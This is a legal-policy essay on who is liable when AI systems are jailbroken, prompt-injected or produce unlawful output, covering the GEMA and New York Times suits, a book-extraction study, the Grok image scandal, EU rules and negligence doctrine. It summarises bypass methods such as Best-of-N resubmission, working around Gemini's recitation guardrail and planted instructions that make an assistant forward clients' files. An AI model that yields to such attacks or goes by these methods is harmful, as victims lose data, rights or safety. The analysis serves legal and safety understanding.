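The claim must also specify the version of the system tested, including its instructions, tools and filters. If the deployer connects the assistant to a payment system a month later, the earlier result doesn't cover attempts to steal money. A model maker's result can support a claim about the model, but the deployer needs its own test of what it has built around the model. That test needn't be expensive. For a small business with a narrow chatbot, 300 varied and independent prompts without a failure would support a claim that fewer than 1% of such prompts cause harm, which may be enough if the worst outcome is an embarrassing answer.

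For rare and catastrophic harms, a deployer should say openly that finding no failures in red-teaming can't establish safety. It should also name the other evidence it relies on, such as a restriction that prevents the agent from taking the dangerous action. How much a careful test would help the deployer in court is a separate liability question, but an exaggerated claim is unlikely to help.

Many deployers depend on their suppliers for the necessary figures. In a preliminary review of nine public documents from leading AI companies, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both harmful outputs and trials. None of the documents gave enough information to tell how far the trials depended on one another. A deployer that repeats a supplier's statement that testers "observed no harmful outputs" may therefore not know whether the evidence supports a harm rate below 1% or below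 0.001%.

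## When the output itself is unlawful

Some outputs can break the law as soon as an AI system produces them or shows them to somebody, even if a user asked for them. Examples include copied song lyrics, a false accusation against a named company and a sexual picture of a real woman. Weapon instructions from a chatbot differ because the harm depends on what somebody later does with them.

When the output itself is unlawful, the deployer loses some of its usual arguments. Anthropic could play down Amazon's bypass of Fable 5 on the grounds that other models gave the same help, but copyright owners keep their rights even if pirated copies already exist elsewhere. Careful red-teaming can show that unlawful outputs are rare, but each one is still unlawful. The deployer can still argue that the user committed the wrong, and that argument gets stronger the harder the user had to work to get the output.

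### Song lyrics on request

GEMA, the German society that collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, sued OpenAI because ChatGPT reproduced lyrics from GEMA's repertoire. The prompts were essentially simple requests for the lyrics of a named song. According to the law firm CMS, OpenAI argued that users should be responsible for any infringement because ChatGPT generates its answers in response to their prompts.

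The Munich Regional Court disagreed on 11 November 2025. It found that OpenAI had selected the training data, built and operated the system, and determined its architecture, while the user's prompt merely triggered processes inside the model, as Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* explains. German lawyers call the underlying test *Tatherrschaft*, roughly "control over the act". According to an editor's headnote to the judgment, LG München I (2025), control can pass to a user who provokes the output, but simple prompts don't amount to provocation.

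OpenAI therefore lost partly because its users had made so little effort. A company whose user spent a week breaking its safeguards could use the same test in its defence. The headnote sets no threshold of attempts or skill at which control passes to the user.

The court also found an infringement that doesn't depend on the user. Meese (2025) reports in *Munich Regional Court upholds GEMA’s claim against OpenAI* that the court treated the lyrics memorised in the model as a reproduction, separate from the one in ChatGPT's answer. A user's prompt can't have put the lyrics in the model. On this reasoning, a claimant could use even a jailbreak as evidence of what the model contains, and it would be no defence that the claimant had provoked the output.

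The court largely granted GEMA's claims for an injunction, information about the use of the lyrics, and damages, but dismissed its claims about personality rights. Bird & Bird note that the court recognised how hard it is to remove training data from a finished model but still required OpenAI to prevent further infringements. In practice, OpenAI might have to filter answers, buy licences or retrain later models.

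None of this is final, because OpenAI appealed. The appeal is before the Munich Higher Regional Court, according to Hogan Lovells' case summary *GEMA v. OpenAI*, and Förster (2026), a German law professor, listed it as pending in April 2026.

### The New York Times and "hacking"

In the United States, OpenAI has made a stronger version of the argument about users. The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 and attached examples of ChatGPT repeating its articles almost word for word. In a February 2024 court filing, OpenAI claimed that the newspaper had "paid someone to hack OpenAI's products" and had needed tens of thousands of attempts to get those results. The Times replied that it had only prompted the system with the opening words of its own articles.

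Despite that argument, Judge Sidney Stein let the main copyright claims go ahead in April 2025, including the claim that OpenAI contributed to infringement by its users. At that stage he had to assume that the newspaper's factual allegations were true, so he didn't decide whether its prompting was abusive or whether that would excuse OpenAI.

Even if OpenAI's count is right, it is a poor answer to the claim that the company copied the articles in the first place, and is more relevant to how much the newspaper lost. Few people would make 10,000 attempts to avoid paying for a subscription, so outputs that rare probably lost the Times few readers. The loss could be larger if an article's opening sentence is enough to extract the rest, although readers would still have to want the article enough to go to the trouble of getting it from a chatbot.

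### Whole books from commercial chatbots

In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) measured how much effort such copying takes. Between mid-August and mid-September 2025, they tried to extract thirteen books from four commercial models. Eleven of the books were in copyright in the United States. They gave each model a short opening passage, usually a sentence or two, and asked it to continue. If the answer roughly matched the book, they kept asking for more, without supplying any further text from the book in the main runs.

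They scored the result as

share recovered = words in long matching passages / words in the book

A passage counted only if it had at least 100 matching words, in the right order and with no large gaps. This rule excludes chance resemblances and pages that merely imitate the plot. The table shows the results for *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*.

| Model | Jailbreak attempts before it began | Share of the book recovered | Longest passage, in words | Cost of the continuation requests |
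|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 258 | 95.8% | 6,658 | $119.97 |
| GPT-4.1 | 5,179 | 4.0% | 821 | $1.37 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | None | 76.8% | 9,070 | $2.44 |
| Grok 3 | None | 70.3% | 6,337 | $8.16 |

These results come from single runs with settings chosen separately for each model, so they can't be used to rank the models. Most experiments with copyrighted books recovered 10% or less of the text. Claude also produced nearly all of Orwell's *1984*, which is still in copyright in the United States, and of two older books that are in the public domain there. As a check, the team tried a novel published on 31 July 2025, after all four models' training data ended, and every model failed at the first step. This is good evidence that the models had memorised the other books.

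The 4.0% recovered from GPT-4.1 still amounts to about 3,200 words. The model refused to continue after the first chapter, but the team recovered more by starting again at each chapter and repeating refused requests, which took more effort and more of the book's own text. A refusal therefore doesn't show that the rest of the book is missing from the model.

Whether the team had to bypass safeguards is less clear than the table suggests. For Claude and GPT-4.1, they used Best-of-N, which resubmits a request with random changes. Gemini and Grok complied with the plain request, but Gemini's guardrail against reciting copyrighted text interrupted early runs until the researchers found a way around it. They also adjusted the length of answers for each model to avoid filters. Under the Munich test, Grok 3 looks closest to the lyrics case. OpenAI and Anthropic could argue with some justification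 that the researchers had provoked their models, while Google's position would fall in between.

The method matters as evidence rather than as a way to pirate novels. The $120 it cost would buy several copies of the book, and Ahmed and colleagues quote an earlier paper's remark that "there are easier and more effective ways to pirate a book". In two American rulings of June 2025, on suits against Anthropic and Meta, the judges held that training on books can be fair use, within limits. Both also noted that the plaintiffs had brought no compelling evidence of models reproducing their works. Plaintiffs in later suits can now use the method to look for such evidence, though Ahmed and colleagues accept that adversarial prompting may count in the company's favour.

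All four models are old. The team warned the companies in September 2025, and when it checked again three months later, the procedure still worked on some of the systems.

### What users got from Grok

Getting Grok to make sexualised pictures in early 2026 took far less work. People on X replied to other users' photographs and asked Grok to "put them in a bikini", according to PinkNews' *Ofcom makes ‘urgent contact’ with X over Grok generated child abuse material* (2026). Delany's *EU opens probe into Musk’s Grok over sexual AI deepfakes* (2026) reports that requests to "remove her clothes" also worked.

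Fortune (2026) cites an analysis, first reported by Bloomberg, that put Grok's output at about 6,700 sexually explicit or "undressing" images an hour. What Elon Musk called "adversarial hacking" can't plausibly explain that volume. If each image had taken as many attempts as GPT-4.1 needed to begin reciting *Harry Potter*, users would have needed to send Grok about 35 million requests an hour. Some people may well have used jailbreaks to get more extreme pictures, but the requests that caused the outcry were plain.

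Musk had a better argument when he said that other chatbots and editing tools can alter pictures in the same way, and his complaint is fair if regulators ignore those tools. But Grok was built into X, and according to researchers cited by Fortune, this created an unprecedented system for distributing such images. Grok could put a fake nude under the victim's own post, while someone who makes one on his own computer still has to find an audience.

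X also showed that it had considerable control. Taylor Wessing (2026) reports that by the morning after Musk's statement, X had announced steps to stop Grok from putting real people in revealing clothing. But the steps reportedly didn't cover the separate Grok assistant on X, and on 15 January people in Britain, France and Belgium could reportedly still make pictures of real people in swimwear.

Ofcom, the British communications regulator, had contacted X by 6 January and opened a formal investigation under the Online Safety Act on 12 January. The investigation could lead to fines or restrictions on the service, according to Bloomberg's *Musk’s X Probed by UK Over Grok’s Thousands of Sexualized Images* (2026). Fortune reports that a European Commission spokesman called the images "illegal" and "appalling". The Commission opened its own investigation on 26 January.

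Neither regulator had announced a decision by 30 March, when the law firm RPC reviewed the cases in *Online safety regulators investigate X over Grok AI chatbot images* (2026). RPC frames the issue as whether X met its duties to protect users from illegal content when it let people make such pictures. On that approach, the important question is what X should have expected and prevented. The users' effort still counts as evidence, because a company would almost certainly foresee a request that thousands of people are making in public.

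### The EU ban on intimate images

European lawmakers had pressed for a ban on nudification apps since the Grok scandal, and the European Parliament made it a condition of a wider deal on the AI Act, according to The Next Web's *Brussels strikes deal to thin out AI Act and outlaw nudification apps*. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) adds two prohibitions to Article 5 of the Act. One concerns systems that make realistic intimate images of identifiable people without their explicit consent, and the other concerns child sexual abuse material. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) confirms that both apply from 2 December 2026.

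The Next Web described the deal as a ban on tools whose "primary purpose" is to undress people. The adopted text goes further and does reach general systems that lack safeguards. A company may not put a system on the EU market if

the forbidden material is its intended purpose

or if

the material is a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome, no significant technical modification is needed to get it, and the system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards

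A general image generator can therefore be unlawful even if its maker never intended it to produce images that undress people. The maker may still sell a generator that is technically able to produce such images if its safeguards are good enough.

The user's effort matters because of the words "significant technical modification". Retraining an open model to remove its refusals would probably count as one, while a cleverly worded request would not. Recital 12, part of the Regulation's explanatory preamble, says that safeguards must take account of "reasonably foreseeable circumvention". They must also match the state of the art and demonstrably prevent the material or sufficiently reduce its likelihood. The company must correct misuse that it observes or others report.

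This rules out most of the "hacking" defence, since the company has to guard against known jailbreaks and fix them. But a new jailbreak that defeats state-of-the-art safeguards doesn't by itself prove a breach. The ban is thus a standard of reasonable care backed by a prohibition, and its wording leaves much to argue about. The article requires safeguards that "reliably prevent" the material, which sounds stricter than the recital's "sufficiently reduce", and neither sets an acceptable failure rate. If a system produces a forbidden picture once in 1,000 attempts, lawyers could dispute whether that outcome is "reproducible".

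The product's provider must build in safeguards. A business that merely uses the product breaks the ban only if its purpose is to make the forbidden material. An advertising agency that edits furniture photographs with a poorly safeguarded image generator therefore does not break the ban, even if the generator should never have been on sale.

The ban may also not cover the request that made Grok notorious, which was to put women in bikinis. It covers realistic depictions of intimate parts or sexually explicit activity, and the recital excludes partly nude pictures in which the intimate parts stay hidden. A picture of an adult in an ordinary bikini would therefore probably fall outside the ban, however humiliating, unless it was altered to remove her clothes. Pictures of children come under a separate definition in a 2011 directive. The Regulation leaves national remedies for privacy and dignity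 in place, so a woman shown in a bikini may still have a claim.

Companies also risk breaking the law when they test their safeguards against child abuse material, because a tester who succeeds has produced an illegal image. The Regulation leaves room for testing where national law recognises a "without right" defence, and recital 13 mentions red-teaming. A company that tests in several countries will have to check the law in each before it follows the usual advice to try thousands of prompts.

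### Google's summaries

The German ruling on Google that Schneier relies on concerns a false statement, which took the user even less effort to get. Two publishers from a Munich media group complained about Google's AI Overviews, the summaries that appear above its search results. According to UTS (2026), anyone who typed in the publishers' names and accepted Google's autocomplete suggestion, "scam", got a summary that wrongly linked the publishers to scams. So (2026) reports in *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* that Google's system had confused the publishers with other companies.

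On 28 May 2026, the Munich Regional Court issued an interim injunction against Google over accusations its AI Overviews had made against publishers. The judges treated the summaries as distinct content attributable to Google, not as a list of links (Connor, *German court holds Google liable for fake AI answers*, 2026). Google told The Decoder that the summaries are designed to "reflect" information already on the web (*Landmark German ruling declares Google's AI Overviews are Google's own words*, 2026). That defence would be stronger if the web pages had made the accusations, but Google's software had attributed other firms' conduct to the publishers.

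A careful customer who wants to know whether a publisher is honest would add "scam" to a search, though Google could call that fishing for an accusation. He is much more like Jake Moffatt, who asked Air Canada's chatbot an honest question, than Chris Bakke, who wrote the dealer's promise himself. The ruling is therefore weak authority for cases where a user dictates a false accusation and gets it back. Such a user knows where the words came from, and nobody else reads them unless he passes them on.

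The case is harder when an attacker plants text on a web page so that Google's summary repeats a lie to other people. The readers are innocent, as in any indirect prompt injection, and the summary still appears as Google's own content. The court's reasoning would probably support an order to stop repeating the lie, however much work the attacker put in. Damages are a separate question, because Google may have had no chance to prevent the first publication.

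The two publishers sent Google a cease-and-desist letter earlier in the year, but Google didn't correct the summary, according to Tech Newsday's *German court rules Google liable for false statements in AI Overviews* (2026). Even a court applying a negligence standard might have ruled against Google after that. However, the injunction is provisional, and Google was set to appeal, according to So's mid-June report.

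### Red-team findings and American law

A claimant in the United States would face more obstacles. In *Where's the Liability in Harmful AI Speech?* (2023), Henderson, Hashimoto and Lemley examine whether the bad outputs that red teams find would expose a company to liability for defamation, speech that forms part of a crime, or wrongful death. They conclude that liability is possible but hard to establish, and that it depends heavily on how the system works.

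One obstacle to liability is Section 230, a 1996 statute under which an online service generally isn't treated as the publisher of information somebody else provided. A search engine that displays a sentence from a newspaper has a good claim to this protection. A chatbot that invents a criminal conviction has a much weaker claim, because nobody else provided that information. Many products do something in between, such as summarising several pages and adding a mistake. Henderson and colleagues argue against giving AI systems blanket immunity, but they also don't think every harmful output should lead to liability.

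Defamation law also requires that a false statement reach somebody other than its victim, and generally that the speaker was at fault. A red-teamer who gets a chatbot to call a stranger a thief knows that the claim is a test result, so the transcript alone probably does the stranger little harm. If a customer later gets the same accusation from an ordinary question and believes it, the transcript matters much more, because it shows that the company knew the chatbot could make the claim. The tester's effort matters again here, since a false claim that took 5,000 attempts gives the company much less warning of what ordinary customers might see than one that appeared on the first try.

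If a record of failures makes a company easier to sue, its lawyers may prefer that nobody test too thoroughly or write down the results. Henderson and colleagues urge courts and policymakers to consider how liability affects design incentives, and the same concern applies to testing. A court could reduce the problem by giving a company credit for finding and repairing a fault, while treating a failure to look for obvious faults as negligence in itself.

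## Liability when an attacker causes the harm

Suppose a thief emails a firm's AI assistant and tricks it into forwarding a client's tax documents. He borrows money in her name, and nobody finds him. In most English-speaking countries, the client's best hope of compensation is to sue the firm for negligence. She would have to prove that the firm owed her a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused her a loss of a kind courts compensate.

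American judges often take the details of tort law from the Restatements of Torts, in which the American Law Institute, an organisation of judges, lawyers and scholars, sets out rules drawn from decided cases. A Restatement has no legal force until a court adopts it, and the law differs between states.

### Duty

Under section 7 of the Third Restatement, people ordinarily owe reasonable care to anyone their conduct puts at risk of physical harm. Under section 19, conduct can lack reasonable care if it foreseeably combines with or permits someone else's misconduct. A hospital that let strangers' emails reach an AI agent that can change prescriptions would owe its patients care under these sections, even if only an attacker could cause an injury this way.

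A company that merely learns of a danger it did not create usually has no duty to step in, unless it has a special relationship with the victim or the wrongdoer. OpenAI made a similar argument in federal court about the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University, saying that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn anyone (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*). A widow suing over the shooting says ChatGPT helped the gunman plan it and argues that the First Amendment doesn't protect the company (Law360, *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*). If she can prove that ChatGPT helped him, she doesn't need to show that OpenAI had a duty to warn, because supplying help is the company's own conduct.

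The suits over the February 2026 school shooting in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia, make it harder for OpenAI to say it could not have known. According to one complaint, reported in NPR's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026), the company's systems flagged the alleged shooter's account for "gun violence activity and planning" eight months earlier. OpenAI says it closed the account and did not learn of a second one until after the shooting. The plaintiffs allege that its investigators wanted to alert the police and that executives overruled them. OpenAI disputes the claims about its internal decisions and has asked the court to dismiss the first seven suits, arguing that British Columbia is the better place to hear them.

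These cases give companies a reason not to search conversations for threats, because a company that searches will learn of dangers that a less careful company would miss. If every alarm created a duty to call the police, companies would either search less or report large numbers of harmless people, since most alarms about rare crimes are false. A narrower duty, for threats that a trained person has reviewed and found credible, would avoid much of this.

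### Breach and the Hand formula

A company breaches its duty if it takes less care than a reasonable company would. Judge Learned Hand put this into algebra in *United States v. Carroll Towing* (1947), a case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbour while its attendant was away. If B is the burden of a precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the loss, leaving out the precaution is careless when

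B < P × L

Section 3 of the Third Restatement uses the same factors, though it doesn't ask judges or juries to do arithmetic.

For a company that already has some safeguards, the formula has to apply to each additional one:

B < (P before − P after) × L

Suppose a successful attack on an assistant would cost a firm's clients $5 million, and the chance of one is 4% a year. A control that costs $40,000 a year would cut this to 1%. It saves an expected

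(0.04 − 0.01) × $5,000,000 = $150,000

so a reasonable firm would buy it. A second control costs $300,000 a year and would cut the remaining risk from 1% to 0.5%. That saves only $25,000, so the firm can leave it out without being negligent.

The client's lawyer might make the second control look like a bargain by comparing its $300,000 cost with the whole $5 million. The firm's lawyer might bundle the two controls, which together cost $340,000 and save $175,000, to suggest that the firm needed neither, although the first was clearly worth having.

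| What the firm buys | Yearly cost of controls | Expected yearly loss to clients | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither control | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 |
| The $40,000 control | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 |
| Both controls | $340,000 | $25,000 | $365,000 |

Under reasonable care, a firm that buys the first control has done enough, and its clients bear the remaining $50,000. Under full responsibility, the firm pays that $50,000 too, but it still has no reason to spend $300,000 to save $25,000. In this example, the firm compensates more victims under full responsibility but buys no more security controls. It might give the assistant fewer files, though, because it pays for every theft. If only the attacker is responsible, and nobody can find him, the firm saves money by buying neither control, unless it worries about its reputation.

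### Estimating risk when attackers adapt

Attackers, unlike the barges in Hand's example, tend to look for weak points, so the probability of harm depends partly on the defence and on who has noticed its weaknesses. A firm that estimates the 1% by replaying known attacks may be badly wrong, as the adaptive attacks by Nasr and colleagues showed.

A court can often reach a sensible verdict on a control without accepting anyone's exact estimate of the risk that would remain. The $40,000 control is worth buying if it cuts the yearly risk by at least 0.8 percentage points, since 0.8% of $5 million is $40,000. Reasonable care would still require it if the remaining risk were 3%, three times the estimate. But if adaptive attackers leave the risk at 3.8%, the control saves only $10,000 a year, and the firm should spend its money elsewhere, perhaps on removing the assistant's ability to send files.

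The size of the loss is also uncertain, because an email that fools one client's assistant may fool the rest on the same day. If one attack costs a dozen clients $5 million each, the loss is $60 million, and the $300,000 control breaks even. Insurers face the same problem. Keith (2026) reports in *Panel* that experts at a congressional panel in October 2026 said AI risks are hard to price because the technology changes quickly and different companies' systems may share weaknesses.

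The burden of a control also includes the work lost because of it. A control that stops an assistant from answering half of its legitimate requests may cost a company far more in lost work than in software, and companies will tend to exaggerate that loss in court.

The standard of reasonable care will also change. The law firm Frankfurt Kurnit warns that care considered reasonable today may look like negligence once industry standards are settled, according to PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026). A company can't always wait for its industry to adopt a precaution, either. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), Judge Learned Hand held tugboat owners responsible for lacking working radios, although few tugs carried them.

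### When a crime breaks the chain

The client also has to prove that the theft wouldn't have happened if the firm had taken care. The first control, which cuts the risk from 4% to 1%, would stop three out of four attacks, so without other evidence it would more likely than not have stopped this one. The second control would stop only half of the remaining attacks, which is just short of "more likely than not".

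A defendant may be able to use the argument Anthropic made about Fable 5, that other models gave the same help. If a criminal who got an attack script from one company's model would otherwise have used a free model and done the same damage, the first company's poor safeguards may have made no difference. That result is troubling if every company can make the same argument, and a jury may doubt that the criminal would have bothered to try another model.

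A defendant whose carelessness made a crime possible can still argue that the deliberate crime was a "superseding cause", meaning that it broke the chain between the carelessness and the harm. Under section 448 of the Second Restatement, a criminal who exploits an opportunity that somebody else carelessly created usually breaks the chain, unless the careless person should have realised that the situation was likely to arise and that somebody might take advantage of it. The victim's case is strongest under section 449, where the crime doesn't free the careless person from liability if the likelihood of that crime is one of the hazards that made the conduct careless. The Third Restatement reaches much the same result in sections 29 and 34, which limit liability to harms that result from the risks that made the conduct wrongful.

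An accounting firm that leaves its AI assistant free to send clients' private files to unknown addresses is careless because someone might steal them, so when someone does, the firm can't use the theft as an excuse. But if the thief finds a client's home address in her tax return and attacks her over an old quarrel, a court could well hold that the violence was outside the risk that made the firm's security careless. If a shelter that hides women from violent partners used the same assistant, an attack by one of those partners would be the kind of harm the shelter had to guard against.

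The rule makes the "hacking" defence weak for known kinds of attack, such as planted instructions. But it doesn't make the company liable for every successful attack, because the victim must still prove that the company should have done more. If the company had every control that was worth its cost, the claim fails because there was no breach of duty, and the court doesn't need to consider the attacker's role.

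The same conversation can also raise separate causal questions. Stein-Erik Soelberg killed his mother, Suzanne Adams, and then himself. Both estates are suing OpenAI, and their lawyers say ChatGPT fed his delusions. On 13 April 2026, Judge Richard Seeborg let the federal suit by Soelberg's estate continue alongside the state suit by Adams's estate, according to Legal Newsline's *OpenAI can’t pull plug on family’s suit claiming ChatGPT provoked murder-suicide*. He reasoned that whether the chatbot caused her death by encouraging harm to others isn't necessarily the same question as whether it caused his by encouraging self-harm.

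If a court finds the company liable, it may then have to decide how much of the damage the company pays for. Section 14 of the Restatement's volume on apportionment makes a company that failed to protect somebody against a specific intentional wrong pay the wrongdoer's share as well as its own. Some states instead let the jury assign most of the blame to the criminal, which can leave the victim with little if the criminal has no money or can't be found. Where section 14 applies, a negligent deployer owes as much as it would under a rule of full responsibility.

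### Damage

Courts readily compensate people for physical injury and property damage. They are much more reluctant when carelessness causes only financial loss, because such losses can spread widely, and the Restatement recognises no general duty to avoid causing them. An accounting firm's client can often overcome this obstacle, since the firm has a professional duty to her or has promised to keep her files safe. A stranger whose details were in those files has a weaker claim.

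If an attacker has only copied a client's file, even the client may have nothing to sue for yet. The US Supreme Court held in *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021) that a risk of future harm alone doesn't entitle someone to damages in federal court. Individual suits therefore give companies too little reason to prevent leaks that affect many people slightly.

### FTC v. Wyndham

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, can act where individual customers can't easily sue. Its best-known security precedent is its case against the hotel company Wyndham, whose systems hackers broke into three times in 2008 and 2009. According to the FTC, the hackers took the payment details of more than 619,000 customers and caused at least $10.6 million in fraudulent charges. The agency alleged that Wyndham had stored card details in readable text, used easily guessed passwords, and failed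 to put firewalls between its hotels' systems and its corporate network.

US law forbids unfair business practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury that consumers can't reasonably avoid and that isn't outweighed by benefits to consumers or competition. In *FTC v. Wyndham Worldwide* (2015), a federal appeals court quoted section 449 of the Restatement and rejected Wyndham's argument that a business doesn't treat its customers unfairly when criminals attack the business. The court described the unfairness test as a comparison of costs and benefits, including the probability and size of the harm and the cost of stronger security, and so in effect applied Hand's reasoning to computers.

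Wyndham also argued that nobody had told it what security the law required. The court replied that the company needed only fair notice that its conduct could fall short of the legal standard. The FTC had published a guide for businesses and earlier complaints against other companies, and by the third break-in Wyndham also had the first two as a warning.

The standard is reasonable care, enforced by the FTC rather than the victim. For deployers of AI systems, published warnings about prompt injection could serve the same purpose as the FTC's guide. A company that had already suffered a theft by prompt injection and changed nothing would be in much the same position as Wyndham before the third attack. A company that had restricted its agent's permissions and fixed known weaknesses could argue that the cost-benefit test favours it.

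The appeals court decided only that the case against Wyndham could proceed. Wyndham settled later that year without a fine, agreeing to a security programme and regular audits. In *LabMD v. FTC* (2018), a different appeals court threw out an order that told a medical laboratory to maintain reasonable security without saying what it had to do. The FTC can therefore call a company's security unreasonable, but its orders must specify what the company has to do, which is difficult when the right safeguards change every few months.

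### Raine v. OpenAI

The misuse defence is harder to assess when the person who got around the safeguards is the one who died. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, took his own life in April 2025 after long conversations with ChatGPT. His parents sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, that August. According to MLex's *Artificial Intelligence*, their claims include wrongful death, as well as strict liability and negligence for defective design and failure to warn. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that the parents blame "deliberate design choices" OpenAI made in releasing its GPT-4o model.

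In its answer of 25 November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused Adam Raine's death. To the extent that anything could count as a cause, it blamed "misuse, unauthorized use, unintended use, unforeseeable use, and/or improper use", according to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Court Filing Cites Adam Raine’s ChatGPT Rule Violations*. The company argued that Raine had broken its terms of use and disguised his intentions to get past its safeguards, as The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide* reports. It also said that ChatGPT had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he used it, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025).

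This is close to the position that only the attacker is responsible, except that here the victim is in the attacker's role. But under California's standard jury instructions, a manufacturer escapes liability for misuse only if the misuse was so extraordinary that it wasn't reasonably foreseeable, and the jury should therefore treat it as the sole cause of the harm. OpenAI will find it hard to meet that test, because a company that forbids users to bypass its safeguards presumably expects some of them to try, and it isn't extraordinary for a distressed teenager to hide his reasons for asking.

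The 100 referrals are evidence that the safeguards often worked, and OpenAI can use them to argue that it took care. But they also suggest that the system had many signs of danger from one account, so the family can ask why the conversations continued. Raine's earlier suicidal thoughts are relevant to causation but don't settle it, because a product can make an existing danger worse.

No jury has weighed these arguments yet. On 3 February 2026, San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) grouped Raine with 11 other suits against OpenAI, over the objection of Raine's father and the bank that represents Suzanne Adams's estate. The order stayed all 12 suits, including any challenges to the pleadings, until a judge took charge of the group. In October, lawyers filed four more suits that they expected to join the group, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard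 and Hendrix, 2026).

Eight state attorneys general also sued OpenAI on 14 October, relying mainly on consumer protection law. They accuse the company of making unfounded safety claims and note that some of its guardrails are easy to circumvent. On this theory, an easy jailbreak counts against the company because of what it told parents, regardless of who typed the prompt. A company that had made more modest claims about its safeguards would face less liability.

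Since 1 January 2026, a California law known as AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from defending themselves by arguing that the AI caused the harm autonomously. OpenAI can still argue that a user caused the harm, and can still dispute causation and foreseeability.

### The AI Act's duty to resist attacks

The EU's AI Act sets security duties, and regulators can fine a company that ignores them even if nobody has suffered a loss. Article 15 requires "high-risk" systems to be appropriately accurate, robust and secure throughout their life, and to resist attempts by unauthorised third parties to alter their use, outputs or performance by exploiting weaknesses. High-risk systems include many of those used for hiring, credit scoring and policing, as well as safety components of regulated products such as medical devices.

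The dangers listed in the article include poisoned training data, inputs designed to make a model err, and attacks on confidentiality. Providers must take measures to prevent, detect and respond to such attacks "where appropriate", and the measures must suit the circumstances and the risks. This duty clearly covers an instruction planted in a job applicant's CV to make a hiring system rank him first.

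A jailbreak fits less neatly, because the attacker may be an authorised user. The Act addresses this through "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which Article 3 defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from reasonably foreseeable human behaviour or interaction with other systems. Article 9 requires providers of high-risk systems to assess the risks of such misuse and reduce them to an acceptable level. The Act therefore assumes that some attacks will succeed and requires reasonable care, with more documentation than an American court would demand.

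The Act places these duties mainly on the system's provider. Most customer-service chatbots aren't high-risk, so Article 15 doesn't apply to them at all.

The Act places separate duties on the makers of the largest models. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations. Article 55 requires the maker of such a model to carry out and document adversarial testing, reduce the systemic risks it finds, report serious incidents and secure the model against theft. It doesn't specify what result the testing must achieve. A maker that ran five red-teaming campaigns and failed to break the model each time would have done some testing, but it would still have to show that it had assessed and reduced the risks, and five failed attempts would be weak evidence of that.

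The duties for the largest models have applied since August 2025. Article 15 was due to apply to most high-risk systems from August 2026, but the regulation that banned AI-made intimate images postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, such as hiring tools, and to 2 August 2028 for those built into regulated products. If a manipulated system rejects someone's application before then, they can't rely on Article 15, though data protection and discrimination laws still apply.

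### The new Product Liability Directive

A fine under the AI Act goes to the state and does not compensate the victim. In 2025 the European Commission dropped a proposed directive that would have made it easier to sue over AI under national fault rules. The new Product Liability Directive (2024/2853) therefore matters more. It covers products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. Products already on sale before then stay under the old rules, unless a later change is substantial enough to make them new products.

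The directive treats software, including AI systems, as a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet. A "manufacturer" is anyone who develops a product, has one developed, or puts their own name on one and presents themselves as the maker. A company that substantially modifies someone else's product and makes it available also counts. A software firm that sells a chatbot under its own brand is therefore a manufacturer even if another company supplies the model. The company that made the model can also be liable, as the maker of a defective component.

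A victim must prove damage, a defect and a causal link between them, but not carelessness. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Under Article 7, courts must consider factors such as reasonably foreseeable use and relevant safety requirements, including those on cybersecurity. Weak security is a defect when it makes the product less safe than the public may expect. Since nobody can expect an assistant to resist every attack, one successful injection doesn't prove a defect. But it would be hard to argue that an assistant isn't defective if it obeys a well-known attack and deletes a family's photographs.

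Under Article 10, a court must presume that a product is defective if it breached a mandatory safety requirement intended to protect against the damage the victim suffered. Once Article 15 of the AI Act applies, a medical system that failed that article's security requirements could be found defective unless the manufacturer rebutted the presumption. A court can also presume a defect or a causal link if the victim shows that it is likely but technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove.

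Under Article 13 of the directive, a manufacturer's liability isn't reduced because a third party's act also contributed to the damage. The preamble gives the example of somebody exploiting a cybersecurity vulnerability. If a hacker and a defect together cause €100,000 of damage, the victim can claim all of it from the manufacturer, which may then try to recover money from the hacker. The rule puts this burden on the manufacturer because it can usually be found and can spread the cost over its customers. A court may still reduce the award if the victim was at fault, for instance by ignoring a security update. A user who jailbreaks a system and hurts himself could therefore receive less, or nothing.

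This rule comes closer to full responsibility than any other here, but a manufacturer can still avoid liability in several ways. It can argue that scientific and technical knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect, though individual countries may exclude this defence. The defence would help if the attack was truly new, but hardly at all if it was indirect prompt injection, which companies have discussed publicly for years. The preamble also says that information isn't a product. A company whose chatbot gave dangerous instructions would probably argue that the text is only information, but the maker of an agent that deleted files could not make that argument.

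The directive covers death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm), damage to private property, and the destruction or corruption of data that isn't used for professional purposes. It doesn't cover privacy violations or purely financial losses on their own. It wouldn't cover the theft of the tax documents in the opening example, because the thief copied them without destroying them.

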